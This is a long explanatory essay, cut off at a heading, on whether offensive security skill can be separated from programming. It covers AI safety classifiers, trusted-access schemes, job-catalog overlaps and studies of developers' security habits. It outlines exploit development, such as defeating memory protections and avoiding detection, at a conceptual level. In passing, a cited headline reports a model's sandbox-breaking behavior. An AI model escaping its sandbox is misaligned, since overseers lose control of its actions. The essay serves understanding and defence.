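# How separable offensive security skill is from ordinary software engineering

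## What offensive security is and what it means to separate it from programming

Offensive security is the part of computer security concerned with attacking systems. It includes finding flaws in software, working out what an intruder could do with them, and often carrying out the attack to prove it works. Criminals and spies do this work, as do employees, contractors, students and hobbyists who have the system owner's permission. Software engineering, which is the writing, testing and repair of programs, draws on many of the same abilities, since someone who understands a program well enough to fix it can often see how to break it. Companies that build AI models now have a practical reason to ask how separable the two skills are. The models that write software well have also become good at attacking it, and a company that wants to sell the first ability and withhold the second needs to know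 whether that is possible.

### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit. Official usage is broader. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists eighteen definitions of *vulnerability*. Several include weak procedures and internal controls as well as code, and one reads, in full, "The inability to withstand adversity." For a comparison with programming, the relevant sense is a flaw in software.

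Vulnerability discovery is the search for such flaws by reading code, testing or using automated tools. Exploit development is turning a known vulnerability into a reliable way to cause unauthorized behavior. An attacker needs both, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains, but someone good at one may not be good at the other.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how AI models handle security requests, defines these stages using an old flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. A security analysis explains that one PHP function mishandles errors and can write data outside its own area of memory. A proof of concept is an input that crashes PHP, which shows that the flaw is real and that someone can reach it. An exploit gives an outsider remote control of the server. *CyberDualEval* also reports that public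 collections use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, so the labels on real files are a poor guide to how dangerous the files are.

Some vulnerabilities are never turned into working exploits. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a sixteen-year-old flaw that a model from the AI company Anthropic found in FFmpeg, a library that many video services rely on. They think it would be hard to build a working exploit from it. A flaw in the operating system FreeBSD did prove exploitable, but only the attempt to write an exploit showed that a standard protection did not cover that piece of code. Someone who had only read the source code might have concluded that the protection would stop any attack. Defenders therefore have reason to write exploits too, because doing so shows them which flaws need fixing first.

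A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a system in order to report its weaknesses. The testers usually work under agreed constraints, but the attacks can be real. In one definition from NIST's *penetration testing* entry, testers attack live systems with "the same tools and techniques used by actual attackers."

A red team is a group with permission to play the adversary against an organization, while a blue team defends it. WTOP (2026), a Washington news station, traces the practice to Cold War military planning, when the US armed forces set "enemy" teams against their own strategies. A red team imitates a particular kind of opponent and tests how well the defenders respond, which goes beyond running a scanner or working through a checklist. In NIST's *red team exercise* entry, the target is an organization's missions and business processes, which is broader than any one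 program.

A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a practice exercise in which the solver exploits a specially prepared system to retrieve a hidden text, the flag. Students and professionals compete in CTFs, and AI developers and government testers now use them to grade models because a program can check whether the solver found the flag. A cyber range is a larger version, a simulated network of many machines on which the solver has to carry out an attack from start to finish.

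Many people do all this legally. Penetration testers work under contract, and large organizations hire outside red teams or employ their own. Bug bounty programs pay outsiders who report flaws. Researchers look for vulnerabilities in widely used software and tell the maintainers privately before publishing; Carlini and colleagues give maintainers up to 135 days. Students practice in events such as the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, *Defensive Refusal Bias*, 2026). All of these people have permission, and without it many of the same actions would be crimes.

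### Four senses of separability

Whether offensive security is separable from programming is really several questions, and they can have different answers.

One question is whether the two fields involve different tasks. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives four increasingly aggressive requests that all start with a scan of the same private codebase. The first is to look for syntax errors and unused imports, which is routine maintenance. The second is to look for common security flaws. The third adds writing exploits for any flaws found, and the fourth adds finding targets on the internet and attacking them. Maintenance and attack are plainly different activities, but scanning for flaws is part of both software engineering and offensive security.

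Whether two skills are separable depends on whether ability in one predicts ability in the other. A person or a model can be excellent at fixing vulnerabilities and very poor at exploiting them. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's main model, was good at finding and fixing vulnerabilities, but Carlini and colleagues report that it almost never managed to develop an exploit by itself. About a month after publishing that assessment, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was strong at both.

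Offensive security and programming are separable in training if a developer can teach or remove one ability without affecting the other. Carlini and colleagues write that nobody explicitly trained Mythos Preview for its security skills. They attribute those skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. If that is right, a developer who trains a model to program better also makes it better at hacking, even without intending to. However, this is a developer's account of its own model, and it leaves open whether someone could remove the skill afterwards.

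Separability of requests is about what an observer can tell from a user's message. Campbell and colleagues give the example "how does this persistence mechanism work?", where a persistence mechanism is a way for an intruder to keep access to a machine. Both analysts cleaning up infected computers and people writing malware ask this question.

Proof that hackers and programmers share their skills would not prove that their requests are impossible to tell apart. Linder and colleagues' examples include a request to convert a folder of images to another format and a request to encrypt the system files of a remote Windows machine. Both call for a script that goes through a folder and changes every file in it, and a programmer who can write one can probably write the other. Yet nobody reading the two requests would mix them up, so a filter could work well here even though there is no separate "hacking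 skill" to remove.

A maintainer repairing a program and an intruder breaking into it need different skills for much of their work. The maintainer has to write a fix that leaves everything else working, and the intruder has to get in without being noticed. With an AI model, however, both can start with the same request. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview an instruction that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. An expert might have typed much the same words. A reader can't tell from the request alone how much the sender knows or what they want the flaw for.

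### Restricting the topic, the person or the ability

The distinction matters because each way of restricting a model leans on a different kind of separability.

A topic restriction blocks a request because of its subject or activity, whoever sends it. Anthropic says it expects the safeguards on its public model Claude Fable 5 to block penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development until it has better ways to limit access to known good actors. It acknowledges that many of these activities are part of security professionals' daily work. Such a rule depends on requests being separable, and it does the most damage where they are not. Linder and colleagues object to broad topic bans for this reason. They would have developers judge the technical content of each request instead: how much of an attack it would carry out, how much harm could follow, how much expertise it supplies, how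 much it helps defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. These criteria draw finer distinctions than a topic ban, but they still sort requests without checking who is asking.

Restricting access by person opens a topic to some users and keeps it closed to others. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls such schemes differential access. It gives automated penetration testing as a case where they might be needed, since defenders can use the same tool to find weaknesses to fix that attackers can use to find a way in. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses to a single prompt, a request for a proof of concept for a published vulnerability, differ by level of access. The system flags an ordinary user's chat or the model offers a harmless substitute, while a vetted defender gets a working demonstration. Because the prompt is identical,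 the response depends on what OpenAI knows about the sender. This approach can work even when requests are impossible to tell apart, provided that the company can check identities and has some idea of what its users are authorized to do.

A restriction on the ability itself either changes the model to remove the skill or keeps the model from most users. Anthropic took the second approach in April 2026, when it gave access to Mythos Preview only to a limited group of defenders and providers of critical software. Everyone else went without the model's programming ability as well as its hacking ability. A model that programs superbly but cannot write exploits would avoid that loss. Building one requires offensive skill and the training behind it to be separable from programming, which is much harder to establish than a difference in wording.

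A model's skill at security work is separate from how often it refuses that work, and product names can make the two easy to confuse. OpenAI writes that it trained its first GPT‑5.5‑Cyber model mainly to be more permissive about security work, and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than the ordinary GPT‑5.5.

The question became pressing in 2026 because models had become capable enough to worry the companies that wanted to sell them. That spring the UK's AI Security Institute tested two models on a simulated corporate attack of 32 steps. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), GPT‑5.5 completed it in two of ten runs and Mythos in three. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos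 5* (2026) states that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the November versions keep this arrangement.

Once the public and restricted versions are the same model, much depends on how well the safeguards distinguish attacks from ordinary programming. Mistakes affect people who don't think of themselves as working in security. When Anthropic tightened Fable's safeguards that summer, it acknowledged that the new filter would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

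### What a classifier is and how it can go wrong

The filter is a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories, as a spam filter sorts mail. On a model like Fable, it is a separate AI system that checks for signs of misuse and can stop the main model from responding. Developers can build a classifier from written rules. Anthropic describes revising a similar filter for biology by rewriting the rules about what to allow, producing training examples from them, retraining the classifier on those examples and testing the result. When the classifier flags a request, the user may get an error message or an answer from a less capable model, which is called fallback. Restricting a topic on Fable therefore also temporarily limits the ability available to the user.

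A user may not notice the difference between a refusal by the model and a block by a classifier. The main model writes a reply declining to help when it refuses, but a block involves no such reply, so *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) counts the two outcomes separately. The distinction matters because the company can adjust the classifier without retraining the model, and because critics can direct their complaints at the right one. When Saebo and colleagues tested models whose parameters are private, nearly all the refusals they recorded came from the providers' filters rather than the models.

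Classifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive is a legitimate request that the classifier blocks, such as a programmer's request for help with a crash. A false negative is a harmful request that gets through, perhaps because the sender has disguised its purpose. Making a given classifier stricter reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and relaxing it does the reverse. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless or low-risk requests as a "safety margin," and says it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

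Better training can reduce both errors at once, but only where the classifier can detect some difference between legitimate and malicious requests. Suppose a penetration tester with a signed contract and an intruder without one send identical requests. A classifier that sees only the text has to treat them alike, so it must either block the tester or help the intruder. The tester can't fix this by mentioning the contract because, as Campbell and colleagues point out, attackers often claim to be security researchers too.

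## Which steps programmers, penetration testers and exploit developers share

Programmers and attackers send AI models similar requests partly because some of their work is the same. One way to see how much is to follow a flaw from the first crash to a finished patch, and then from the same crash to a finished exploit.

### One buffer overflow, two paths

A buffer is memory that a program sets aside for data of a certain size. Suppose a photo viewer sets aside 256 bytes for a picture's title, then copies in the title from the file without checking its length. If the title is longer than that, the viewer writes past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever is stored next to it, which is called a buffer overflow. The user usually just sees the viewer crash.

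When a user reports the crash, the maintainer first has to reproduce it. That can take a while, because the program may not crash until it uses the overwritten data, perhaps in a different part of the code. Once the crash is repeatable, the maintainer uses a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows its memory, to work backward to the line that copies the title. Then they cut the user's file down to just the long title and turn it into a test that triggers the fault every time.

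An exploit developer with the same crash report takes the same three steps, for much the same reasons. Neither the programmer nor the exploit developer can do much with a crash that happens one time in fifty, or with one they don't understand.

After that, the maintainer has further work, nearly all of which an exploit developer can ignore. The maintainer wants the long title to have no effect, so they add a length check. They also look for the same mistake elsewhere and run the new test along with all the old ones. In a widely used program, the fix itself may be the easy part. Mozilla's *Security Bug Approval Process*, a set of rules for Firefox developers, includes a form for the riskiest security patches. On it, developers state which older versions have the flaw, how hard it would be to adapt the fix to them, and how likely the patch is to break something else.

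The exploit developer wants the long title to have a particular effect, so they need to know what sits next to the buffer and whether overwriting it can change what the viewer does next. They also have to get past the system's protections. Modern operating systems put parts of a program at unpredictable addresses and refuse to run ordinary data as code, and compilers add checks that stop the program when they detect overwritten memory. Getting past these may take a second flaw. The exploit also has to work reliably on machines with different versions and settings, because a failed attempt crashes the viewer and may alert someone.

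Two of the AI benchmarks Epoch AI describes measure the steps before and after this split. CyberGym gives a model a description of one of 1,507 past vulnerabilities, and the model must cause a crash, which is roughly the last shared step. ExploitBench covers the exploit developer's remaining steps. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and counts up to sixteen capabilities that a solver can gain on the way to running its own code, such as reading any part of memory.

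Some vulnerabilities don't let an attacker run code, but a maintainer still has to fix them. A third benchmark, ExploitGym, contains 898 real vulnerabilities, and its creators told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60 to 70 percent of them let an attacker run code, even with the standard protections turned off.

In practice, the work of fixing a flaw and the work of exploiting it overlap somewhat. Maintainers often need to estimate how easy a flaw would be to exploit, because Mozilla and other developers decide how urgently to release a fix partly on that basis. Anthropic points out that exploit developers can sometimes build an exploit from a security patch, because the changed lines show where the mistake was.

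A penetration tester may skip most of both paths. If the viewer's version number matches a published vulnerability, the tester can report it, or use an existing exploit to show what an intruder could do. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's job description, *Penetration tester*, lists common vulnerability databases among the tools used. Looking up a flaw and judging what it means for one company's network takes much less knowledge of how memory works than writing the exploit did.

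### When a regression test is also a proof of concept

After fixing a flaw, maintainers usually keep the test that triggered it and run it on every later version, in case someone reintroduces the mistake. This regression test is only worth keeping if it fails on the old code and passes on the new code. For the photo viewer, it could be a picture with a very long title and an instruction to open it.

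If a program mishandles pictures with very long titles, one such picture can serve as both a regression test and a proof of concept. CyberGym accepts a proof of concept only if it crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the patched one, because a crash in both may mean the solver found a different bug. A careful maintainer likewise checks that a regression test fails before the patch and passes after it.

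A regression test and a proof of concept can differ because the test can call the faulty function directly from inside the program, while an attacker has to reach that function from outside, for example through a file that the victim opens. If the test starts from such a file, it is already a proof of concept without any changes, though still not an exploit.

The danger of publishing a test that triggers a security flaw depends mostly on how many people still run the old version. Firefox's source code is public, and according to Mozilla's *Security/Firefox/Security Bug Life Cycle*, outsiders watch changes to the code to spot security patches, with both documented and suspected cases involving Firefox. Mozilla was especially firm about not publishing such tests with the fix. It told developers to publish them separately, usually a few weeks after the fixed version came out (four weeks in one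 example), so that users had time to update. If the flaw had never reached a released version, developers could publish the test as soon as they had fixed every affected branch of the code.

Withholding the test now gains less time because, according to Mozilla's current rules, AI tools can use most security fixes to work out what the flaw was and how to trigger it, and in many cases to produce a proof of concept that shows some control over the program. Mozilla now relies mainly on shipping fixes quickly and has dropped the special approval step for most security patches. It kept the step for the worst flaws, where an attacker who has taken over the part of Firefox that displays web pages could go on to take over the main browser process. Developers should still avoid sending tests for serious flaws to Mozilla's public test servers, because the tests often show exactly what is wrong.

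A programmer who asks an AI model for a regression test and an attacker who asks for a proof of concept may want the same file. The programmer can show the model the patch, but so can an attacker if the software is open source, because those patches are public. The patch does suggest that somebody has fixed the flaw.

### Testing a web application

Corrupting a program's memory is specialized work. Employees and attackers have even more in common when they work on a web application. For example, if an online shop lets customers log in, view past orders and request refunds, three people with quite different jobs might all start by listing its endpoints, the addresses at which it accepts requests.

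Quality testers, system administrators and penetration testers all list a system's endpoints, and may well use the same scanning tool to do it. The quality tester makes sure each endpoint has a test. The system administrator checks what the company has exposed to the internet and whether it still needs all of it. The penetration tester looks especially for pages that everyone else has forgotten.

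The quality tester, the administrator and the penetration tester also all check logins and permissions. The quality tester creates two customer accounts and checks that neither can open the other's orders. The administrator checks which employees can issue refunds and removes the accounts of people who have left. The penetration tester logs in as a customer and requests another customer's order, which can be identical to the request the quality tester sent.

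The logs are also useful to all of them. The quality tester reads them to find out why a page failed, and the administrator checks them for patterns such as hundreds of failed logins from one address. A penetration tester who has access can see how the shop responded to unusual requests and whether anyone would have noticed them. Vulnerability analysts, who test networks, need to be able to review logs and recognize past intrusions, according to *NICE Framework v2.2.0 Protection & Defense (PD) Category*, a reference copy of some US government job descriptions.

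The quality tester, the administrator and the penetration tester act differently only after they find a flaw. If the shop shows one customer another customer's order, the quality tester files a bug report. The administrator searches the logs to see whether anyone has already exploited the flaw. The penetration tester tests, within the limits the client has agreed to, whether the same mistake gives access to a staff account and perhaps other machines.

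With the photo viewer, the exploit developer needed a lot of extra skill to get from a crash to control. Here, the test that reveals the flaw already does what the owner wanted to prevent, and a thief would only have to repeat it with real customers' orders. The regression test, the proof of concept and the exploit are therefore nearly the same thing for a flaw of this kind.

Career paths also suggest that the jobs are closely related. The US Department of Defense career guide *671 System Testing and Evaluation Specialist* lists vulnerability assessment and secure software assessment among the common next jobs for a tester. The department's *622 Secure Software Assessor* lists system testing among the next jobs for an assessor, so people apparently move in both directions.

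### How much the job descriptions overlap

The NICE Framework, NIST's catalog of cybersecurity jobs in the United States, allows a rough count of what the roles share. It describes each job with numbered statements about tasks, knowledge and skills, and the same statement can appear under several jobs.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists 113 statements of knowledge and skill for software developers. The closest match is the list for software security assessors, who look for flaws in programs. CISA's *Software Security Assessment* has 104 statements for that role, and 97 of them are also on the developer's list. The other seven have little to do with attacking anything, including two about customers and two about deploying software securely. Both lists include knowledge of penetration testing tools, but of the two roles, only the assessor has penetration testing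 as a task.

That figure probably overstates how similar ordinary programmers are to security testers. The developer role in NICE, a catalog of cybersecurity jobs, includes threat modeling and writing vulnerability reports, and many working programmers have never done either.

The overlap is much smaller for people who test whole networks. NICE assigns that work to the vulnerability analyst, as CISA's *Perform authorized penetration testing on enterprise network assets* shows. Of the analyst's 81 knowledge and skill statements, 33 are also on the developer's list, and six of those 33 concern privacy, law, policy or risk management. The analyst also needs skill in social engineering (manipulating people into giving access) and has to know a good deal about passwords, permissions and network traffic. The two lists come from different versions of the framework, so the count of shared statements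 may be slightly off.

Network penetration testers seem to have more in common with people who defend networks than with people who write software. Counting tasks, the vulnerability analyst has 96 statements and shares 34 of them with the developer. In *NICE Framework v2.2.0 Protection & Defense (PD) Category*, the vulnerability analyst shares 59 with the defensive cybersecurity analyst and 48 with the incident responder, who deals with break-ins. Longer lists tend to produce more matches, but the incident responder's list is shorter than the developer's, so length can't explain that larger overlap. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security likewise asks penetration testers for two to three years of experience in advanced security operations.

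The NICE Framework no longer covers people who attack foreign networks for the government. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.0.0* (2025) removed twelve military and intelligence roles and left them to a separate Defense Department catalog. CISA's *Perform penetration testing* shows that, before the change, this task belonged to both the software security assessor and the exploitation analyst, whose job is to penetrate targeted networks. NIST withdrew only 275 of the 789 statements attached to the twelve roles. It kept the rest because they were already used for other jobs or might be useful for them.

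The Defense Department (DoD) catalog allows a comparison with people who attack for a living. Its *Software Developer* role describes a fairly ordinary programming job in 103 statements. *Cyberspace Capability Developers* build tools for attack and surveillance, *Exploitation Analysts* find ways into targeted networks, and *Cyberspace Operators* work inside those networks. In the table, the counts in the NICE rows include knowledge and skill statements. The counts in the DoD rows also include task and ability statements, but leave out eight statements that all four DoD roles share.

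| Role | Catalog | Statements | Also on that catalog's developer list |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Software security assessor | NICE | 104 | 97 (93%) |
| Vulnerability analyst | NICE | 81 | 33 (41%) |
| Cyberspace Capability Developer | DoD | 115 | 37 (32%) |
| Exploitation Analyst | DoD | 118 | 1 (1%) |
| Cyberspace Operator | DoD | 138 | 0 (0%) |

The people who build attack tools are programmers, and the 37 statements they share with ordinary developers are mostly about programming tasks such as debugging, code review, testing, secure coding and version control. Their list also includes reverse engineering, which is working out what a program does without its source code, and a lot of work in assembly language, which is very close to the instructions a processor runs.

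The count of zero shared items for operators exaggerates the gap, because matching the lists by meaning would show more overlap. For example, both lists include writing and modifying source code in languages such as C, but under different numbers and in different words. Still, most of the operator's list has no counterpart in software development. It covers evading security products, keeping access to a target, extracting passwords and moving from one machine to another, and it has a lot about planning and debriefing missions.

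In these counts, a statement about privacy law weighs as much as one about debugging, so the percentages are only a rough guide. They also describe what employers ask for, not whether a good programmer would make a good exploit developer.

The catalogs also differ in where they place authorized attackers. NICE puts network penetration testing under "Protection and Defense." According to DoD's *DCWF Readiness Bulletin*, the department approved a new Red Team Specialist role in April 2025 under "Cyberspace Effects," a category that also includes offensive operations.

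### Which skills ordinary engineers use

The boundary is easier to see when we break the work into smaller skills. Neither catalog records how often people use a skill, so the frequencies below are estimates based on the developer lists and ordinary practice.

| Skill | Use in ordinary engineering | What an engineer does with it | What an attacker or authorized tester does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
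| Reading unfamiliar code | Daily | Reviews a colleague's change or maintains an old program | Looks for mistakes that an outsider can reach |
| Debugging | Daily | Traces a crash to its cause | Does the same, then works out what the crash makes possible |
| Scripting | Daily | Automates builds, tests and chores | Automates scans and adapts tools |
| Networking | Sometimes, daily for administrators | Finds out why two services can't connect | Maps machines and the services they run |
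| Reverse engineering | Almost never, outside a few specialties | Works with old or undocumented software | Looks for flaws in software without its source code |
| Defeating protections | Almost never | Checks that a new protection works | Turns a crash into control |
| Avoiding detection | Almost never | Has no routine use for it | Keeps an intrusion or a red team exercise unnoticed |
| Running an operation inside a network | Almost never | Administers machines with the owner's permission | Moves from the first machine to more valuable ones |

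The first three skills in the table are enough for most of the shared work on the photo viewer. Once the roles diverge, the exploit developer also needs to know how to defeat protections, and an intruder who uses the finished exploit may need the skills in the last two rows as well. The most distinctively offensive part of the work is in the bottom half of the table.

However, a skill that programmers almost never use may still be routine for defenders. In NICE, people who examine computers after a crime need to know about reverse engineering, disguising code and the methods intruders use to destroy evidence. Some engineers also design the protections that exploit developers try to get past. DoD's task list for ordinary developers includes designing countermeasures against the exploitation of weaknesses in programming languages, and the same statement appears on its list for people who build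 attack tools.

The last row overlaps with system administration. DoD's operators need to understand how administrators run Windows or Linux machines, check what each user can do, transfer files and read device configurations. Administrators do much of this every week. Copying a file to a server leaves a trace in its logs, which administrators have no reason to care about, but an operator needs to know beforehand what the server will record and whether anyone is likely to look.

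## What studies of human developers and hackers show

Researchers have tested whether good programmers are also good at security by giving them tasks that contain a security problem and checking how they handle it. Most of these experiments measure whether programmers avoid writing vulnerabilities, which is easier to test than whether they can find or exploit them.

There are two possible explanations for these results. One is that people don't learn security just by programming, so even experienced developers will do badly at it unless they have studied it. The other is that developers could write secure code but often don't because nobody asked or paid them to, or because they have never heard of the flaw in question. If the second explanation is right, a simple instruction or a short explanation should help a lot.

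### Whether experience makes code safer

More experienced developers seem to write slightly more secure code. In *Security Developer Studies with GitHub Users*, Acar, Stransky and colleagues (2017) gave 307 active GitHub users the same security-related tasks, such as storing login details and encrypting text. Years of experience affected both whether the code worked and how secure it was. Being a professional rather than a student made no statistically significant difference, and neither did a background in security. Just over half (162) stored the login details securely.

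Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, found much the same pattern. They hired 159 freelancers to build a small web application where users could register, log in and save a list of websites. A third worked without AI, and the others used the free or paid version of Google's Gemini. The researchers told all of them to pay attention to security, then checked each working submission for five common flaws and gave a point for each one it avoided.

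More experienced programmers scored slightly higher. The paper gives two inconsistent figures, 43 and 23 percent, for how much an extra standard deviation of experience raised the odds of avoiding a flaw. The simple correlation between experience and score was 0.2, so experience accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in scores.

Security experience had no significant effect on scores. Participants who reported some averaged 1.95 points out of five, and those who reported none averaged 2.20. Among participants working without AI, the two groups had nearly identical averages.

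This result is some evidence against the idea that security is a distinct skill, since people who had the skill should have done better. But it tells us very little about professional hackers, because "security experience" included anyone who had taken a course or worked on security in their spare time. Only ten of the 159 had worked at a security company.

Seniority didn't predict much either in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers working with AI coding assistants. Only two participants caught security issues that the task hadn't mentioned. They differed in seniority, and only one had started out in the AI era. Two people are too few to settle the question, but the researchers thought that knowing the particular kind of problem and habitually asking the AI about security mattered more than years on the job.

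### What happens when someone asks for security

The best evidence for the missing-prompt reading comes from a series of experiments on password storage. Instead of storing readable passwords, a website should add a random value called a salt to each one, run the result through a calculation that is hard to reverse, and store the output, called a hash. Someone who steals the database then can't easily recover the passwords. Password storage is a good test because a developer can leave this protection out and the site will still work.

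Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students a day in a laboratory to write the registration code for a social network. They told ten students to store the passwords securely. The other ten thought the study was about how easy some Java tools were to use. The researchers scored each solution out of seven and counted six or more as secure. Four of the students told to store passwords securely reached that score, and nobody in the other group protected the passwords at all.

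The students' knowledge seemed to matter less than what the researchers had asked for. Two students tied for the highest self-rated security expertise, with 23 points out of 28, but the one who had the instruction scored 5.5 and the other scored zero.

Some students had the ability but hadn't thought to use it. In a pilot, participants finished the task and then filled in a survey that included questions about secure password storage. After reading the questions, some participants who hadn't been given the instruction went back to their code and added the protection.

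The researchers later extended the experiment to 40 students. Of the 20 given the instruction, 12 added at least some protection. None of the other 20 submitted a secure solution, though two tried and gave up. Many students said afterward that they would have done better for a real employer.

To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelancers to do a similar task as an ordinary job. They excluded one from the comparison because he suspected a study. Of the 21 freelancers whose job description asked for secure storage, 13 hashed the passwords in their first submission, compared with four of the other 21. More years of Java experience made no detectable difference, but each condition had only about ten people, so the study could have detected only a large effect.

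When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in readable form, the "company" asked for them to be stored securely. Of the 18 people who got this request, 12 then added hashing. The median time to send a new version was about three hours. That seems too short to learn a whole new skill, so most of the 12 presumably needed only the request and perhaps a quick search.

Money probably matters too. When the job description asked for security, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted the job at €100, and 14 of 20 accepted it at €200. One freelancer who received the later request asked for another €20 to do it. However, higher pay didn't significantly improve the security of the code.

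*Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) compared 36 company developers with the students and freelancers. The company developers submitted secure solutions significantly more often than the students and chose better settings than either group, but the instruction still had a significant effect on them. They may have done better because companies hire better programmers, or because people who work at a company get used to caring about security. *Engaging Company Developers in Security Research Studies* (Serafini, Horstmann and Naiakshina, 2024) describes the corporate environment as a significant influence on security behavior, which fits the second explanation.

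### Where asking is not enough

Developers who are told to write secure code may try to and still produce something insecure. Of the 13 freelancers who hashed the passwords after reading a job description that asked for security, only five scored six points. Another five used MD5, an old method that offers little protection because modern hardware can compute it so quickly. Eight freelancers in the whole study used Base64 at some point, which anyone can reverse because it only rewrites data in a different set of characters. One man called the request for security "a piece of cake" and sent back an MD5 version ten minutes later.

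These people had been prompted but lacked the knowledge they needed, which wasn't very deep. Of the four secure solutions in the 2017 study, three used a ready-made function in Spring, a programming framework that some of the students had been assigned. In the combined sample of 40 students, everyone who produced a secure solution had copied and pasted code for it. A developer needs to know that a good method exists and where to find it, but doesn't need to understand why it works.

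In the study by Jost and colleagues, some flaws were also much more common in the web applications than others. The table gives the share of working submissions with each flaw. The Gemini figures are averages of the groups with the free and paid versions.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Without AI | With Gemini |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cross-site request forgery | The site can't tell whether a user meant to send a request | 96% | 95% |
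| Improper input validation | The site accepts data without checking it properly | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | Text from one user can run as code on a web page | 79% | 76% |
| Insecure password storage | A thief could read or easily recover the passwords | 40% | 19% |
| SQL injection | Text from a user can run as a database command | 21% | 11% |

Everyone in this study knew that security mattered. Most of them avoided SQL injection, but hardly anyone avoided cross-site request forgery. SQL injection may be better known, or their tools may have prevented it automatically. Either way, a programmer who avoids one flaw may know nothing about another.

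Votipka, Fulton and colleagues, in *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, analyzed 94 submissions to a programming contest that tested whether programs were correct, fast and secure. The participants had some security experience, and other teams were going to search their programs for vulnerabilities, but they still made security errors. This counts against the simplest version of the missing-prompt reading, because the participants had both a clear instruction to write secure code and an incentive to do so. It doesn't show that security is a distinct skill, however, since good programmers also make ordinary errors when they try hard not to.

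### Finding flaws in other people's code

An attacker usually has to find someone else's mistake. The closest task in a programmer's everyday work is code review, in which one developer reads another's changes before they go into a program.

Mentioning security also helps when developers review code. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) describes an experiment in which 44 freelancers reviewed code that stored passwords insecurely. Mentioning security had a similar effect to the one in the programming studies. In another experiment, many developers who missed a well-known vulnerability during a review could find it after an explicit warning that it was there.

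However, a reviewer who has been warned that a page of code contains a particular flaw only has to recognize it. An attacker facing a million lines doesn't know whether there is a flaw, what kind it is or where to start. Developers may be able to recognize a flaw they are warned about but not find one without help. According to the technology site HackerNoon's summary of earlier research, developers in ordinary reviews, who get no such warning, identify some security issues, such as cross-site scripting, but are not very effective overall.

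The job market also gives some support to the view that offensive security is a distinct skill. Votipka (2020), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, notes that many companies rely on security experts to analyze their code by hand and that qualified experts are scarce. If any competent programmer could do this work, companies could presumably assign it to the programmers they already employ. But the shortage might have other causes, such as programmers finding the work dull or earning as much elsewhere.

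### How the two readings fit together

The readings conflict less than they appear to, because "missing knowledge" can mean missing a little or a lot. A developer who has never heard of bcrypt, a standard way to hash passwords, can learn to use it in an afternoon. An exploit developer needs a much larger body of knowledge about memory and the protections around it. Someone without that knowledge is, in a sense, missing facts, but there are so many, and they take so much practice to use, that it makes more sense to say the person lacks a skill.

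For routine defensive work, the missing-prompt reading fits better. An instruction improved the results of students, freelancers and company developers, and many of them could add decent protection within hours. The distinct-skill reading is more plausible for finding unfamiliar flaws and developing exploits, but the evidence is thin. Nobody in the password and web experiments had to break into anything, and few participants do so for a living. The experiments therefore don't show how quickly a good programmer would learn to write exploits, which matters most to someone worried about attackers.

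### Why AI models may differ from people

People specialize because they have limited time. Someone who spends ten years building online shops usually doesn't also spend them studying how to attack operating systems. A weak link between programming and hacking ability in people might therefore reflect their careers rather than a deep difference between the skills. AI models aren't limited in the same way, because their training text can include programming manuals, bug reports, security patches and hackers' accounts of how they broke into systems.

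A model can have knowledge that it doesn't use when writing code. Gemini had presumably learned a good deal about cross-site request forgery, a standard topic in web security, yet about 95 percent of the applications that people built with its help had that flaw. Jost and colleagues saw only the finished code, so they couldn't tell whether the participants had asked Gemini about it. Models, like human developers, may leave out protections partly because nobody prompts them to think about security.

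If so, that is little comfort to anyone worried about misuse. An attacker who asks a model for a vulnerability has supplied the prompt to think about security, which is missing when a developer just wants a working website. Pay and boredom also limit how long a person will search, but they don't limit the model.

Human experience has already been a poor guide to what models can do. In 2020, Votipka expected vulnerability discovery to require human intelligence for the foreseeable future, but by 2026 Mythos Preview could find vulnerabilities without an expert's help.

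Still, training a model on the work of both programmers and hackers evidently doesn't make it good at everything they do. Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, even though it had presumably been trained on plenty of writing about exploits.

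## Whether coding scores predict hacking scores across AI models

Any single model, including Claude Opus 4.6, can have an unusual mix of strengths, so a better test is to compare many models and see whether those that are best at programming are also best at hacking.

### Removing what all benchmarks share

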